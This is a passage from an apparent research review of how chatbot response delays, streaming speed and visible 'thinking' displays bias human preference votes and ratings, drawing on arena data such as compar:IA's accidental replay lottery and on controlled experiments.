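Some companies collect comparisons from people who are using a chatbot for their own purposes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) is a leaderboard built from such comparisons. People talk to a model of their choice in Scale AI's chat application, which occasionally invites them to compare two answers to their latest message. One answer comes from the model they were already using and the other from a different model. The two answers stream in tandem, and the models' names are hidden. The user chooses the left answer, the right answer,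 "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the winner. Users can decline a comparison only before either answer appears, so they cannot skip one because a model turned out to be slow.

Scale AI measures how long each answer takes to load and includes the difference in its ranking formula. Leaving out a constant and a term for which model was already in the conversation, the formula is

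$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma_1 \Delta_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 \Delta_{\text{formatting}} + \gamma_3 \Delta_{\text{time}}\big)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' scores, and each $\Delta$ is answer A's value minus answer B's. The fitting procedure estimates both the scores and the $\gamma$ values from the votes. If $\gamma_3$ is positive, slower answers win more often than their length, formatting and models' scores would predict.

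Scale AI found that longer waits were associated with higher ratings, though it reports only the direction of the effect, not its size. It suggests that users may subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough thinking, which would be a form of the labor illusion. It also warns that an unmeasured factor could be responsible.

In its own results, versions of Claude with extended thinking beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. Since reasoning models also take longer on harder problems, long loading times may coincide with the prompts where extra thinking improved the answer. Because the formula gives each model one score for all prompts, its estimate of the delay's effect could include that improvement.

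The explanation matters because the adjustment changes the rankings a lot. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh, while Llama 4 Maverick rose from thirteenth to eleventh. These changes correct a bias if users were rewarding the wait itself, but they wrongly penalise Claude if users were rewarding better answers to hard questions.

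*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides from programmers which of two models was slower. Its code editor extension suggests two pieces of code, one above the other. The programmer accepts the top one with Tab or the bottom one with Shift+Tab, and the extension counts this as a vote. It always waits for both models to finish before showing either suggestion. Chi and colleagues chose this design to reduce the influence of latency on preferences.

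Latency still affected whether people voted at all, because programmers were less likely to accept either suggestion the longer a pair took. Votes were rare, at 11,604 from more than 4.5 million suggestions, or about one for every 390. If programmers give up sooner on some tasks than on others, the votes on slow models will come from an unrepresentative set of tasks.

To shorten the waits, Chi and colleagues changed how the extension picks pairs. They used past data to estimate how long the slower model in each pair would take, then made faster pairs more likely without ruling out slow ones. The median wait fell from 1.61 seconds to 1.07. As with Fast Mode, slow models get fewer comparisons. But here the system chooses the pair before anyone becomes impatient, so the researchers know how likely each pair was to be chosen.

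They also log each model's latency, but their analysis of what shapes users' preferences covers only four features of the coding task. The median programmer took seven seconds to choose, measured from when the suggestions appeared, so this time excludes the model's delay.

Copilot Arena also shows how strongly an interface can affect people's choices. Programmers who accepted a suggestion took the top one 86% of the time, an advantage of about 1.8 on the log-odds scale. That is larger than the 1.30 that a display of work added in Buell and Norton's experiment on choosing between travel sites. Chi and colleagues randomised which model went on top, so the preference for the top position makes the votes noisier without favouring any model. Delay doesn't average out this way, because a slow model tends to be slow in most of its comparisons.

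The simplest feedback in a product is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. A delay can affect this kind of data most directly, because the answer isn't compared with a second one, so a general shift in ratings doesn't cancel out.

A company that runs a chatbot can record how long each answer took and match it to the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but outsiders rarely have both pieces of data. WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that Chen and colleagues used, has timestamps for millions of replies but no ratings.

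### Queues for answers and queues for work

Part of a model's response time is often spent in a queue at the server, which the rater experiences as a slow answer. compar:IA had an extreme case of this until October 2026. Chen and colleagues report that a server fault made every other visitor's request wait while one model was slow to answer. Someone comparing two fast models could face a long delay because another visitor was using a slow one. When the developers fixed this, they also let each answer stream at its own pace, so visitors may now see differences in speed that were less visible before.

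Paid raters can also have to wait for work when a platform has no tasks ready. This wait doesn't slow any answer, and it comes before the rater has seen either one, so it gives neither answer an advantage.

A long wait for tasks could still affect the data if it makes raters less attentive. If one vote in ten became a coin toss, an answer that would have won 73% of the time would win about 71%, and the fitted gap between the two scores would shrink from 1 to about 0.89. Random votes pull scores closer together without changing their order. But distracted raters might not choose at random. If they rely more on which answer came first, or on which one seemed to take more work, long waits for tasks would strengthen the effect of slow answers.

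A contractor who is paid a fixed amount per task earns less per hour when a model is slow, so a 20-second delay might annoy them more than it would a contractor who earns an hourly wage.

Evidence on idle time would have to come from paid work, because arena visitors bring their own questions and don't wait for tasks. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors whether the pay was fair and whether the tasks were clear, enjoyable or repetitive, but not about time spent waiting for tasks. Whether idle time affected their ratings is therefore an open question, and the rest of this account concerns the model's delay.

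The table compares how far that delay can reach the rater under each arrangement.

| Way of collecting preferences | What the rater sees | Can the two answers differ in timing? | Is timing recorded? | Exposure to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in advance (InstructGPT, OpenAssistant) | Finished text | No | InstructGPT's list of judgements has no response times | None from the model |
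| Live conversation with a choice at each turn | Two new answers after every message | Yes, unless the interface holds the faster one back | Depends on the platform | Repeated at every turn |
| compar:IA | Two answers that appear together and then stream, with any reasoning in a panel above | Yes, in pace, finishing time and visible reasoning | Total time on the server, since February 2025 | High |
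| Arena | Two anonymous streamed answers, sometimes after a swap to faster models | Probably | Not described in its FAQ | Probably high, and Fast Mode also changes which models people judge |
| SEAL Showdown | Two answers streaming in tandem during an ordinary chat | Yes | Yes, and the ranking formula adjusts for it | High |
| Copilot Arena | Two finished suggestions, shown together | No | Yes, for each model | Affects whether people vote and which models they see |
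| Thumbs in a product | One answer | There is no second answer | The company can record it | Direct, because nothing cancels a general shift in ratings |

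## Waiting before the answer begins: when slowness helps and when it hurts

Many raters see nothing for several seconds after they send a prompt. Buell and Norton's experiments suggest that this wait should lower ratings, because a blank screen shows no sign of work. The evidence from chatbots and other software is mixed. In one experiment, people gave slightly higher ratings to an assistant that took longer to start. In a series of studies on forecasting, people trusted an algorithm less when it was slow.

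### A chatbot that pauses for 2, 9 or 20 seconds

Tan and Yin built a website that looked like ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month and randomly assigned each person one waiting time for the whole session. The server held back every answer so that its first word appeared 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the person sent a message, then released the text to everyone at 25 tokens a second. During the wait, people saw only a pulsing cursor.

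About half of the 240 participants did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan for an online platform for teachers. The others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. Each person completed three tasks, sending five or six messages in total, and then rated the assistant's answers from 1 to 7 on seven scales.

| Wait for the first word | People | Thoughtfulness, average (standard deviation) | Noticed a delay |
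|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 79 | 5.76 (1.18) | 27% |
| 9 seconds | 80 | 6.09 (0.90) | 66% |
| 20 seconds | 81 | 6.11 (0.82) | 82% |

People rated the answers as significantly more thoughtful after waiting nine or 20 seconds than after waiting two. They also found the answers more useful after nine seconds (6.44) than after two (6.19). Usefulness ratings after 20 seconds didn't differ significantly from those after two, although the paper's abstract includes the 20-second wait in this finding. The wait had no detectable effect on the other five ratings, which covered clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trustworthiness and whether the answers met expectations. It also had no detectable effect on how hard people found the work or how often they sent prompts or copied answers.

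Thoughtfulness ratings were 0.33 points higher with a nine-second delay than with a two-second delay, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the nine-second group would give a higher rating than a random person from the two-second group about 59% of the time. This percentage gives an idea of the size of the gap, but it isn't a predicted vote share, because it compares two people who each used one chatbot.

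Testing seven ratings also gives seven chances of a false positive. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.007. The result for thoughtfulness is right at that threshold, and the result for usefulness, at 0.028, is above it. There is therefore fair evidence that a pause makes answers seem more thoughtful, but weak evidence that it makes them seem more useful.

Tan and Yin dropped the 63 people, about a fifth of those with usable records, whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. This makes the results harder to interpret because the rule allowed an overshoot of only 0.4 seconds in the two-second group but four seconds in the 20-second group. It may have removed different kinds of people from each, such as those with slow connections from the fast group. The remaining groups are almost equal in size, but random assignment no longer guarantees that they are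 alike.

Participants also wrote their own prompts, so they didn't all read the same answers. Twelve people said the delay had changed how they used the assistant, seven of them in the 20-second group. One reported putting as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid sending another. Better prompts may have produced better answers, which would explain some of the higher ratings after long waits without any labor illusion. Tan and Yin counted the prompts but didn't have independent judges score the answers. They do cite earlier research by Lee and colleagues on image generators, in which people took long rendering times as a sign of harder thinking and sometimes rated identical output higher.

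The biggest limitation for preference data is that nobody compared two answers, so a pause that raises ratings in general might not help the slower answer in a pair. Chen and colleagues, who studied arena votes on replays, consider the higher thoughtfulness ratings compatible with their own result.

Tan and Yin asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. About 45% described little or no effect. Another 31% thought the AI was thinking or processing, and this was more common after longer waits. About 14% suspected a technical problem, mostly after the longest waits and in advice tasks. Only 7% described the delay as frustrating or disruptive.

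### Slow algorithms and slow colleagues

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In the first two, people imagined working in university admissions or in sales and read about six predictions from either a colleague or an algorithm. The text described three of the predictions as fast ("immediately", for example) and three as slow ("after a long pause"). People judged the colleague's slow predictions more accurate than the fast ones, but they judged the algorithm's slow predictions less accurate.

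The third study, with 486 people, shows roughly how unequal the two effects are. The table gives average accuracy ratings out of 7.

| Source of the prediction | Fast | Slow | Effect of slowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 | +1.51 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 | −0.22 |

Efendić and colleagues attribute the contrast to how difficult people think the task is. In this study, 81% of people said that predicting sales was difficult for a human, and 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. People thought slow predictions had taken more effort, whether a colleague or the algorithm made them. Those who saw more effort in a colleague's prediction also expected it to be more accurate. For the algorithm, perceived effort was unrelated to expected accuracy, perhaps because people saw no reason for a computer to struggle with a calculation.

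This explains why people don't rate an algorithm's predictions higher when they are slow, but not why they rate them lower. If people ignored the algorithm's effort, its slow and fast predictions should get the same rating, so something else must cause the penalty. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, but they didn't test this.

The penalty was larger when people judged forecasts of real football matches. In one study, 236 people each rated 12 forecasts, described as either all fast or all slow. The fast forecasts scored 0.44 points higher than the slow ones on the first match and 0.78 points higher on the last. The gap grew mainly because ratings of the slow forecasts fell. If the same happens with chatbots, a contractor who judges hundreds of answers might come to penalise slow ones more than an occasional arena visitor does.

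In the final study, which comes closest to a vote, Efendić and colleagues gave 200 people 12 forecasts, each randomly labelled with a short response time (0.9 to 2.9 seconds) or a long one (10.9 to 12.9 seconds). People picked three forecasts and earned a small bonus for each one that came true. Fast forecasts made up 63.5% of the 600 picks, an advantage of about 0.55 in log-odds over an even split. This effect is less than half the size of the 1.30 that Buell and Norton found for a display of work, and it runs in the opposite direction.

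But these people read about the delays rather than experiencing them. A label such as "12.3 seconds" draws attention to the time, whereas in Tan and Yin's experiment, a quarter of those who waited nine seconds or more didn't report noticing a delay. A football forecast also gives readers little else to judge, while a chatbot's answer may contain several paragraphs they can assess directly.

The two sets of results may not conflict. Efendić and colleagues mostly asked about accuracy, and Tan and Yin's nearest equivalent, trustworthiness, didn't change with the wait. A person could reasonably think a slow answer was more considered without thinking it more likely to be right. The effect on preference data would then depend on what raters value, and asking them to choose the most accurate answer might produce a different result from asking them to choose the most thoughtful one.

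### When a task seems to deserve the time

If perceived difficulty explains the difference between humans and algorithms, changing the difficulty should change the effect of slowness. Efendić and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 100 people each. They told participants that some predictions were easy, because nine or ten relevant facts were available, and that others were very difficult, because only one or two were. Participants judged slow predictions more accurate than fast ones when the task was difficult. When it was easy, they judged slow predictions less accurate in one experiment and about equally accurate in the other.

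This is good evidence that difficulty matters, though it doesn't explain everything. Even when people knew how difficult each prediction was, slowness significantly improved their opinion of colleagues' predictions overall and had no significant effect on their opinion of the algorithm's. In this experiment, the difficult predictions were also the ones with little information, and there is little reason to expect an algorithm to need more computation when it has only two facts to work from.

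In a supplementary study, Efendić and colleagues described the source of a prediction as either expert or average. People judged slow predictions more accurate than fast ones when the source was average, whether it was a human or an algorithm, but speed made no detectable difference when the source was an expert. So even in this research, people didn't always judge an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate.

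Moral questions may be another exception. In *Reverence over Rapidness*, a talk at the University of Hong Kong, Yang described 12 experiments with 6,971 people. People appreciated an AI more when it took longer to resolve moral trade-offs than otherwise identical trade-offs with no moral element. The problems included how to share out resources and the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The effect disappeared when Yang removed either the moral element or the trade-off, but remained even when the slower decision led to a worse outcome.

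Yang concludes that people mainly apply an intuition that good moral decision-makers should take their time, rather than judging the quality of the decision. Efendić and colleagues give a different account, in which slowness suggests effort and effort suggests accuracy. On Yang's account, raters judging answers to an ethical question might reward a pause even if they don't think it improved the answer.

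People ask chatbots both easy and hard questions. If these findings carry over, a 20-second pause could lower the rating of an answer about the capital of Peru and raise the rating of an answer about a complicated tax problem. These effects might nearly cancel out in the average across all prompts, and a developer who looked only at that average would conclude that delays were harmless.

Reasoning models pause longest on hard problems, where people think a pause is appropriate, so ordinary usage records could make delays look more welcome than they are. Tan and Yin assigned delays at random and found no sign that the effect on ratings differed between creation and advice tasks, but neither included simple factual questions. A better test would randomly assign delays to both easy and hard questions and ask people to compare the answers.

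### Empty waits and the choice of a service

An experiment at Google shows that delays can change what people do without changing what they say they prefer. *User Preference and Search Engine Latency*, by Brutlag, Hutchinson and Stone, describes how 40 people used two mock search engines in 2007, one blue and one yellow. One engine always answered in a quarter of a second, and the other took two, three, four or five seconds, depending on the participant. After 60 assigned searches on each engine, people could choose which to use for ten more.

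Most people reported no preference, and Brutlag and colleagues detected no link between the delay and the preferences people stated. But people's choices did shift. When the slow engine took five seconds, the researchers estimated that someone with no colour preference would choose the fast one 81% of the time. The estimate was 66% for a four-second delay, but it depended on three people. Only eight people tried each of these two delays, so the percentages are rough.

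Tan and Yin found the reverse, that ratings changed but behaviour didn't. One likely reason is that people in their experiment couldn't switch to a faster assistant. People in Google's experiment could, and they chose before seeing the results, so they were deciding whether to wait again.

Raters vote after the wait is over, so an arena visitor saves no time by voting for the faster model. Someone in a continuing conversation might save time if the winning model also writes the next answer. Impatience could then lead them to vote for the faster model even if they thought the slower answer was better.

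Delays seem to be more harmful in speech. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality. A language model wrote the characters' replies, which began after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When nothing filled the silence, people rated the characters as less competent after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5, and were less willing to talk to them again.

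Maslych and colleagues then tested ways to fill the silence. A loading icon with a processing sound did not significantly change any rating. When the characters made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see", people perceived the 4- and 6.5-second responses as faster but did not rate the characters as significantly more competent. Long silences are unusual in face-to-face conversation, so a pause that damages a spoken conversation may be acceptable in a text chat.

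Experience with chatbots may matter too. Maslych and colleagues' review of earlier research notes that people using text chatbots preferred a short delay to a long one or none, because it seemed more realistic. It also describes research by Gnewuch and colleagues in which a typing indicator gave novice users a stronger sense of dealing with somebody. Tan and Yin recruited only regular users, and most of today's raters have seen many AI answers arrive, so findings about novices may apply to few of the people who produce preference data.

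### What fills the wait

The closest modern equivalent of Buell and Norton's travel-site display is a chatbot that shows its "thinking" before it answers. Several recent experiments have studied these displays, but few asked people to rate the answers, and none of those described below asked people to compare two answers.

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. In two of the three groups, a panel appeared for five seconds before the chatbot's advice. One version said the chatbot aimed to be supportive, and the other said it would rely on expert knowledge. The third group saw no panel. GPT-4o wrote the advice from the same instructions in every group, and a separate request generated the panel's text. Like the travel site's animation, the panel showed apparent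 work rather than the process that produced the result.

| Rating | No panel | Supportive panel | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

The supportive panel significantly raised ratings of emotional responsiveness and warmth compared with no panel, while the expert panel raised ratings of understanding and trust. Competence, the rating most relevant to judging quality, didn't differ significantly between the groups. But it rose 0.39 points with the expert panel, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which is similar to the rise in thoughtfulness that Tan and Yin found. The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of that size.

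The panel's wording clearly mattered, since the two versions took equally long but improved different ratings. How much the panel added beyond the wait itself is less clear, because Cox and colleagues describe no matching five-second wait for the group without a panel. Comparisons with that group therefore combine the effects of the wait and the message.

Some participants said the panel made the advice more disappointing. One person who saw the expert version had expected a strategic, personal response and complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". People reacted similarly to unattractive matches on Buell and Norton's dating site, where watching the work made a poor result seem worse. But Cox and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the advice, so their study can't show whether visible thinking widens the gap between good and bad answers.

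Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, did include a matching wait. They had 752 people play hiring managers, who first judged each candidate alone and then saw an AI's recommendation before deciding. One group watched a spinner labelled "AI is thinking". A second group watched a paragraph of the AI's reasoning appear at 20 words a second, and a third watched three paragraphs. The spinner lasted as long as the single paragraph took to appear.

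Each participant judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they had only the information the AI had. For the other 20, they also knew how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, and knew that the AI lacked this information.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Spinner | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| One paragraph of reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% |
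| Three paragraphs of reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% |

Visible reasoning therefore raised agreement by between one and four points. When people had extra information, one paragraph of reasoning raised agreement by about 0.24 on the log-odds scale, less than a fifth of the effect in Buell and Norton's choice experiment. The extra agreement wasn't always justified. Having the personality scores improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the spinner group, but by only 16.2 with one paragraph of reasoning and 15.0 with three.

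Three paragraphs of reasoning were hardly more persuasive than one, although they took about nine seconds to appear instead of about three, judging by a printed example. This fits Buell and Norton's finding that people are fairly insensitive to how much work they are shown. It also suggests that watching for longer adds little once people have seen some reasoning.

Unlike an animation, visible reasoning contains arguments, so people may have agreed more often because it gave them a reason to, sometimes a good one. To separate the effect of the arguments from the appearance of effort, researchers could show everyone the same reasoning, all at once for some people and gradually for others. Chen, Gao and Liang streamed it for everyone who saw it. They also measured agreement with a recommendation, which isn't the same as preferring one answer to another.

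The evidence on thinking displays is thin. They can make a chatbot seem warmer or more trustworthy and make people slightly more likely to follow its advice, but these experiments did not test whether a rater would choose an answer because its model had visibly "thought". A company that collects preference data can avoid the uncertainty by hiding the display, or by treating the reasoning as part of the answer that raters judge and the reward model receives as input.

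### Can raters just check the text?

A rater can read the whole answer, whereas a traveller can't see whether a website searched every airline, so the text might outweigh any impression left by the wait. Yeung and Soman's argument that people judge hard-to-evaluate services by their duration suggests that this happens only if the rater can tell whether the answer is good.

People often can't tell whether an AI's answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates for *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* and showed each of them eight AI answers to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were right, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's workings or an argument written afterwards, with 25 people in each group.

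| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's workings | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw only the answer did barely better than guessing. They judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time when they said they knew the solution, but only 47% of the time when they said they couldn't solve the problem.

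Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that visible workings make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures for the workings don't support this. Seeing the workings raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The study had so few people that the improvement could partly be chance, and people shown the workings still misjudged about two answers in five.

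People also may not read visible text carefully. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which some of a model's reasoning contained errors. Even then, people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. Someone who agrees with an answer may not look for problems in the text that would offset an impression formed during the wait.

The football study is a more direct test because it measured how much people relied on speed. Efendić and colleagues recruited half of the participants in Britain and half in the United States, where people knew less about the English league. Americans chose fast forecasts 67.6% of the time and Britons 59.3%, and speed also had a larger effect on the Americans' ratings. These results are what we would expect if people rely more on speed when they find a forecast hard to evaluate, though the two groups differ in more than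 their knowledge of football.

Tan and Yin's results only partly fit this idea. Readers can judge clarity and relevance fairly easily from the text, and the wait affected neither judgment. Thoughtfulness is harder to judge, and the wait did change how readers judged it. But trustworthiness is at least as hard to judge, and the wait had no detectable effect on it.

The Americans knew less about the league and favoured fast forecasts more strongly, so difficulty in checking an answer doesn't determine whether a delay helps or hurts. One plausible reading of the combined findings is that people rely more on speed when they know less, and that their beliefs about the task determine whether they prefer fast or slow answers.

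A delay is therefore most likely to change a vote when the rater can't check the answers. This is probably common on arenas, where visitors often ask about things they don't already know. Contractors who compare answers in their own field should be less susceptible, and so should anyone judging a request with an easily checked requirement, such as a poem of exactly 14 lines.

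## The same text shown gradually or all at once

Nobody in Tan, Yin and colleagues' experiment on chatbot delays compared a slow answer with a fast one. The French arena compar:IA accidentally provided that comparison in the spring of 2026. To save money, its developers had set their software to randomly either reuse a stored answer or generate a new one when a prompt was repeated. A server fault then made the stored answers appear almost instantly, while new answers still appeared gradually.

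Chen and colleagues used the site's public records to see how this affected votes. Their study gives unusually direct evidence on whether delivery can change preference data, because visitors were casting ordinary arena votes and many of the answers they judged had identical wording.

### A lottery between new and stored answers

From 16 March 2026, compar:IA stored models' answers to opening prompts. It treated two prompts as the same if they differed only in capitalisation or in the spaces around them. It kept up to five recent answers for each combination of model and prompt, and deleted them if nobody sent that prompt to that model for 48 hours.

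When a visitor opened a conversation, the software randomly decided, separately for each of the two models, whether to request a new answer or look for a matching stored one. If it found a match, it replayed that answer, choosing at random if there were several. If it found none, the model generated a new answer.

The developers wanted replays to look like ordinary streaming. Their code split a stored answer into pieces, about fifteen for a longer text, and paused for 0.2 seconds after each one, so a long replay should have taken around three seconds. But the server handled the two answers in a comparison together, and new text from one cut short the other's pause. A replay shown beside an answer that was still being generated lost nearly all its pauses. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, and three-quarters finished within 1.1 seconds. New answers to the same set of prompts took a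 median of 4.3 seconds, and a quarter took more than 20 seconds.

compar:IA shows the two answers only once both have begun, so a visitor waited equally long for the first words of each. One answer then appeared all at once, while the other usually continued to appear gradually. The result is therefore about how text appears, not the initial wait that Tan, Yin and colleagues varied.

### Finding the answers that could have gone either way

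The public data mark the replays but not the new answers that could have been replays. Comparing replays with all new answers would be misleading, because only repeated prompts can produce a replay and people may vote differently on those. Chen and colleagues therefore used the conversation logs to infer which answers were stored at each moment. They counted an answer as eligible if the same model had already written a new answer to the same prompt since the storing began, and if someone had sent that prompt to that model in the previous 48 hours. This gave them 11,699 eligible answers to 1,077 different prompts, and 65% were replays.

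The reconstruction has gaps because the public data omit some conversations, such as those containing personal information. Chen and colleagues excluded 509 of the 8,604 replays in the period because they had no earlier answer in the logs.

The draw seems to have been fair. Among answers from the same model to the same prompt, replays and new answers hardly differed in time of day, the visitor's experience with the site or side of the screen. About 93% of all replays matched an earlier answer word for word. Replays were 1.3% longer on average, which if anything would have helped them, since longer answers tend to win votes.

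Comparisons across different prompts are less reliable. In any given week, the replays came from somewhat smaller models than the new answers, because some combinations of model and prompt were in the store more often than others. Replays also made up 42% of eligible answers until 5 April and 74% afterwards, so a change in the site's visitors between March and May could be mistaken for an effect of replays.

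The main regression deals with both problems. Its outcome is whether the left answer won, and its key variable is +1 if only the left answer was a replay, −1 if only the right answer was, and 0 if both or neither were. Each prompt and each pair of models has its own baseline, as does each combination of week and eligible sides. The estimate therefore comes largely from comparing votes on the same prompt where the random draw came out differently. The regression excludes ties, which leaves 1,005 decisive votes.

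### The size of the penalty

A replay faced a new answer in 474 of those votes and won 22% of them. In the main regression, being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 34 points.

An answer that would otherwise win half the time would win about 24% of the time as a replay, a loss of about 1.1 on the log-odds scale. That is nearly as large as the 1.30 gain from displaying work in Buell and Norton's choice between two travel sites. This result also conflicts with the football study by Efendić and colleagues, in which people preferred the forecasts labelled as fast, and with the suggestion by Termignon and colleagues that their site's visitors might favour faster answers.

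The estimate doesn't depend much on how the regression is set up, ranging from 23.7 to 26.2 points with different sets of baselines and controls. In conversations where both answers were eligible, so the lottery decided how each was delivered, it is 30.3 points (standard error 5.6). Some stored answers may have been out of date, for instance if a visitor asked for today's date, but leaving out time-sensitive prompts only reduces the penalty to 24.7 points. Leaving out the prompt with the most votes reduces it to 24.3.

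### Identical text, different results

A replay is a copy of an answer that an earlier visitor watched being written, so many texts appear in the data in both forms. Of these, 265 received decisive votes both as a new answer and as a replay. Weighting each text equally, Chen and colleagues found that the same texts won 57% of their votes when streamed and 29% when replayed.

That comparison doesn't account for the answer each text competed against. The replay penalty is 29.8 points (standard error 2.8) in a regression that holds the text fixed and controls for whether the opposing answer was also a replay. It is 30.2 points after also controlling for the opposing answer's model and length. Because the text is held fixed, differences in wording can't explain why replays lost.

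The delivery isn't fully random, though. The site can't replay an answer before a model has written it, so the streamed version always came first, by a median of 0.9 hours. Schools use the site heavily, so a student might have seen the same answer on a neighbour's screen an hour earlier and taken it for a canned response. For 44 of the texts, all the relevant appearances were eligible for the lottery, and the penalty was similar, at 28.2 points. But that is a small sample, and the standard error rises to 9.1 when it allows for repeated votes on the same text.

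The lottery randomises delivery, but the answers it compares can differ in wording. Comparing identical texts avoids that problem, but their order can't be randomised. Both comparisons give a penalty of between about 25 and 30 points, so neither weakness seems to matter much.

### Who chose to vote

Most visitors on compar:IA don't vote, and many who do declare a tie. If replays changed who cast a decisive vote, the 25.8 points could partly reflect a different set of voters.

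Replays had no detectable effect on the share of conversations that ended with a vote. Among people who voted, a replay on one side made a tie 9.8 points less likely, from a base of 36.1%. Apparently, some visitors who would have called two streamed answers equal noticed a difference and voted against the replayed one. When Chen and colleagues counted each tie as half a win, the penalty fell to 15.9 points (standard error 2.3). A ranking system that treats ties as half-wins would therefore be distorted less than one that discards them.

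Across all eligible answers, including those nobody voted on, a replay lowered the share that won by 1.5 percentage points and raised the share that lost by 2.3. These changes look small largely because only about 12% of eligible answers came from conversations that ended with a decisive vote.

Chen and colleagues also used a method from the economist David Lee to calculate how much a change in who voted could matter in the worst case. They looked at conversations with exactly one eligible answer. In these, a decisive vote followed 32.2% of replays and 29.0% of new answers. The replays won 20.6% of their votes and the new answers won 51.7%.

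If replays drew in extra voters, those voters made up about a tenth of the people who voted on a replay (3.2 / 32.2). If they all voted against the replay, removing them raises the replays' share to 22.9% and leaves a penalty of about 29 points. If they all voted for it, removing them lowers the share to about 12% and the penalty is about 40 points. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to 20–52 points.

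Even under the most favourable assumption, the penalty is large. However, the method would fail if replays prompted some visitors to vote and discouraged others from voting. These bounds are higher than the main estimate, probably because they don't compare votes on the same prompt.

### The reasons voters gave

Visitors to compar:IA can attach labels such as "complete" or "superficial" to their votes. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often they applied each label to a replay. The first column of figures comes from the lottery and the second from texts that appeared in both forms.

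| Label | Lottery | Same text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Useful | −6.3 | −9.1 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for "useful" in the lottery. In the lottery, visitors also labelled replays "clear formatting" less often and "instructions not followed" more often, but those differences could be due to chance.

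Showing a text faster can't make it incorrect. Visitors choose the labels when they vote, so they may have preferred one answer first and then looked for a reason. The labels don't show that visitors disbelieved any particular claim. They are still a warning for anyone who collects reasons to check the quality of votes. None of these reasons looks like a complaint about delivery, so someone reading them would conclude that the replays were worse answers.

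### When both answers were replays

If replays were penalised only because they look worse beside a new answer, the penalty should disappear when both answers are replays. Votes can't test this, because a penalty that applies to both answers cancels out. Indeed, the left-hand answer won 49% of votes between two replays and 50% between two new answers.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions can be used to test this because a visitor gives each one to a single answer. When both answers were new, each got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time and a thumbs-down 1.5%. The table shows the changes from those rates in percentage points.

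| Answer | Answer beside it | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | New | −3.0 | +2.1 |
| Replay | Replay | −1.4 | +0.9 |
| New | Replay | −1.0 | +0.3 |

A replay did worse even beside another replay, though the drop was about half as large as beside a new answer. The small changes for new answers shown beside replays could be due to chance. Delivery therefore seems to affect both how people judge an answer on its own and how they compare it with the other answer.

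The server fault may have contributed to the smaller penalty. A replay's pauses ended early only when the other side produced text, which another replay did less often than a model writing at full speed. Text may therefore have appeared a little more gradually when both sides were replays.

The penalty also looks larger for longer answers.

| Average length of the two answers | Penalty (standard error) | Decisive votes |
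|---|---|---|
| Under 300 characters | 19.1 (10.0) | 188 |
| 300 to 1,500 characters | 33.8 (13.5) | 272 |
| Over 1,500 characters | 48.1 (6.4) | 545 |

This pattern would make sense, because a one-line answer appears quickly however the site delivers it, but it is weaker than it looks in the table. Chen and colleagues tested for a trend across all the votes, using the length of the model's earlier answers to the same prompt. The penalty rose only slightly with length, and the rise could easily be due to chance. The three figures also average about 39 points when weighted by votes, well above the 25.8 for the whole sample. Each subgroup has fewer prompts whose answers were delivered both ways, so its estimate depends heavily on which prompts those are.

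### Effort or easier reading

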